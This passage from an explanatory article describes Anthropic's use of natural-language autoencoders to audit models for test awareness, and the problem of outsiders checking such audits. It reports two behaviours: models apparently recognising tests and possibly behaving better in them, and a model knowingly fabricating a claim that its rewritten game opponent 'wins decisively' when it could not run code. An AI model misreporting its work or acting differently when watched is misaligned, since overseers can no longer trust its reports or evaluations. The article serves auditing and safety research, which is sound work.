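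Anthropic also used NLAs to look for signs that a model recognised a test without mentioning it, since such a model might behave better in the test than in real use. The NLA's text showed such signs in 16% of conversations in a test of destructive coding, on 26% of problems in a well-known programming benchmark, and in less than 1% of ordinary conversations on claude.ai.

Nobody can check these figures directly, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether they moved in the expected direction. The figures tended to fall when the researchers rewrote test prompts to look more realistic. They rose when the researchers shifted the activations towards a pattern associated with testing, and fell when they shifted them away from it. The measure is therefore useful for comparing tests, but the percentages mean less on their own. In one test about blackmail, the NLA method detected awareness of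 being tested less often than the model wrote about it, apparently because the researchers sampled only 50 tokens from each long response.

Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a more automated audit. An AI investigator with an NLA reviewed conversations that monitoring had flagged, mostly from an early version of the model, and looked for differences between the NLA's text and what the model had written. People then reviewed the findings. Anthropic had used the same method for Claude Opus 5, whose *System Card* (2026) appeared in July.

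In one conversation, the model rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game and reported that the second version "wins decisively" in its runs, although the model could not run code. The NLA's text for that passage included "never actually ran it in the session" and "fabricated-but-plausible experimental summary".

An auditor could have discovered the false report without an NLA by noticing that the model had no tool for running code. The NLA added evidence that the model had registered the report as false while writing it, which is the kind of claim about a model's reasoning that is hardest to verify. The claim could affect the remedy, because a developer might treat knowing fabrication differently from confusion. Anthropic concluded that none of the patterns it found indicated a significant misalignment concern.

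Outsiders have little basis for checking such conclusions. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) points out that research on the inner workings of models has no standard procedure for auditing its findings. It describes two peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory accounts of the same behaviour, and a third that found both were partly right. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, an outside review of another Anthropic audit, calls the system card thorough and open about its limits but argues that some of its verdicts are stated more confidently than the methods justify.

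Anthropic controls the model, the tool and the choice of conversations in its own audits. It has released NLAs for several open models, so outsiders can test the method on those. They would need access to Claude's activations to repeat the audits of Claude, and outside auditors rarely get that much access even to simple scoring models.
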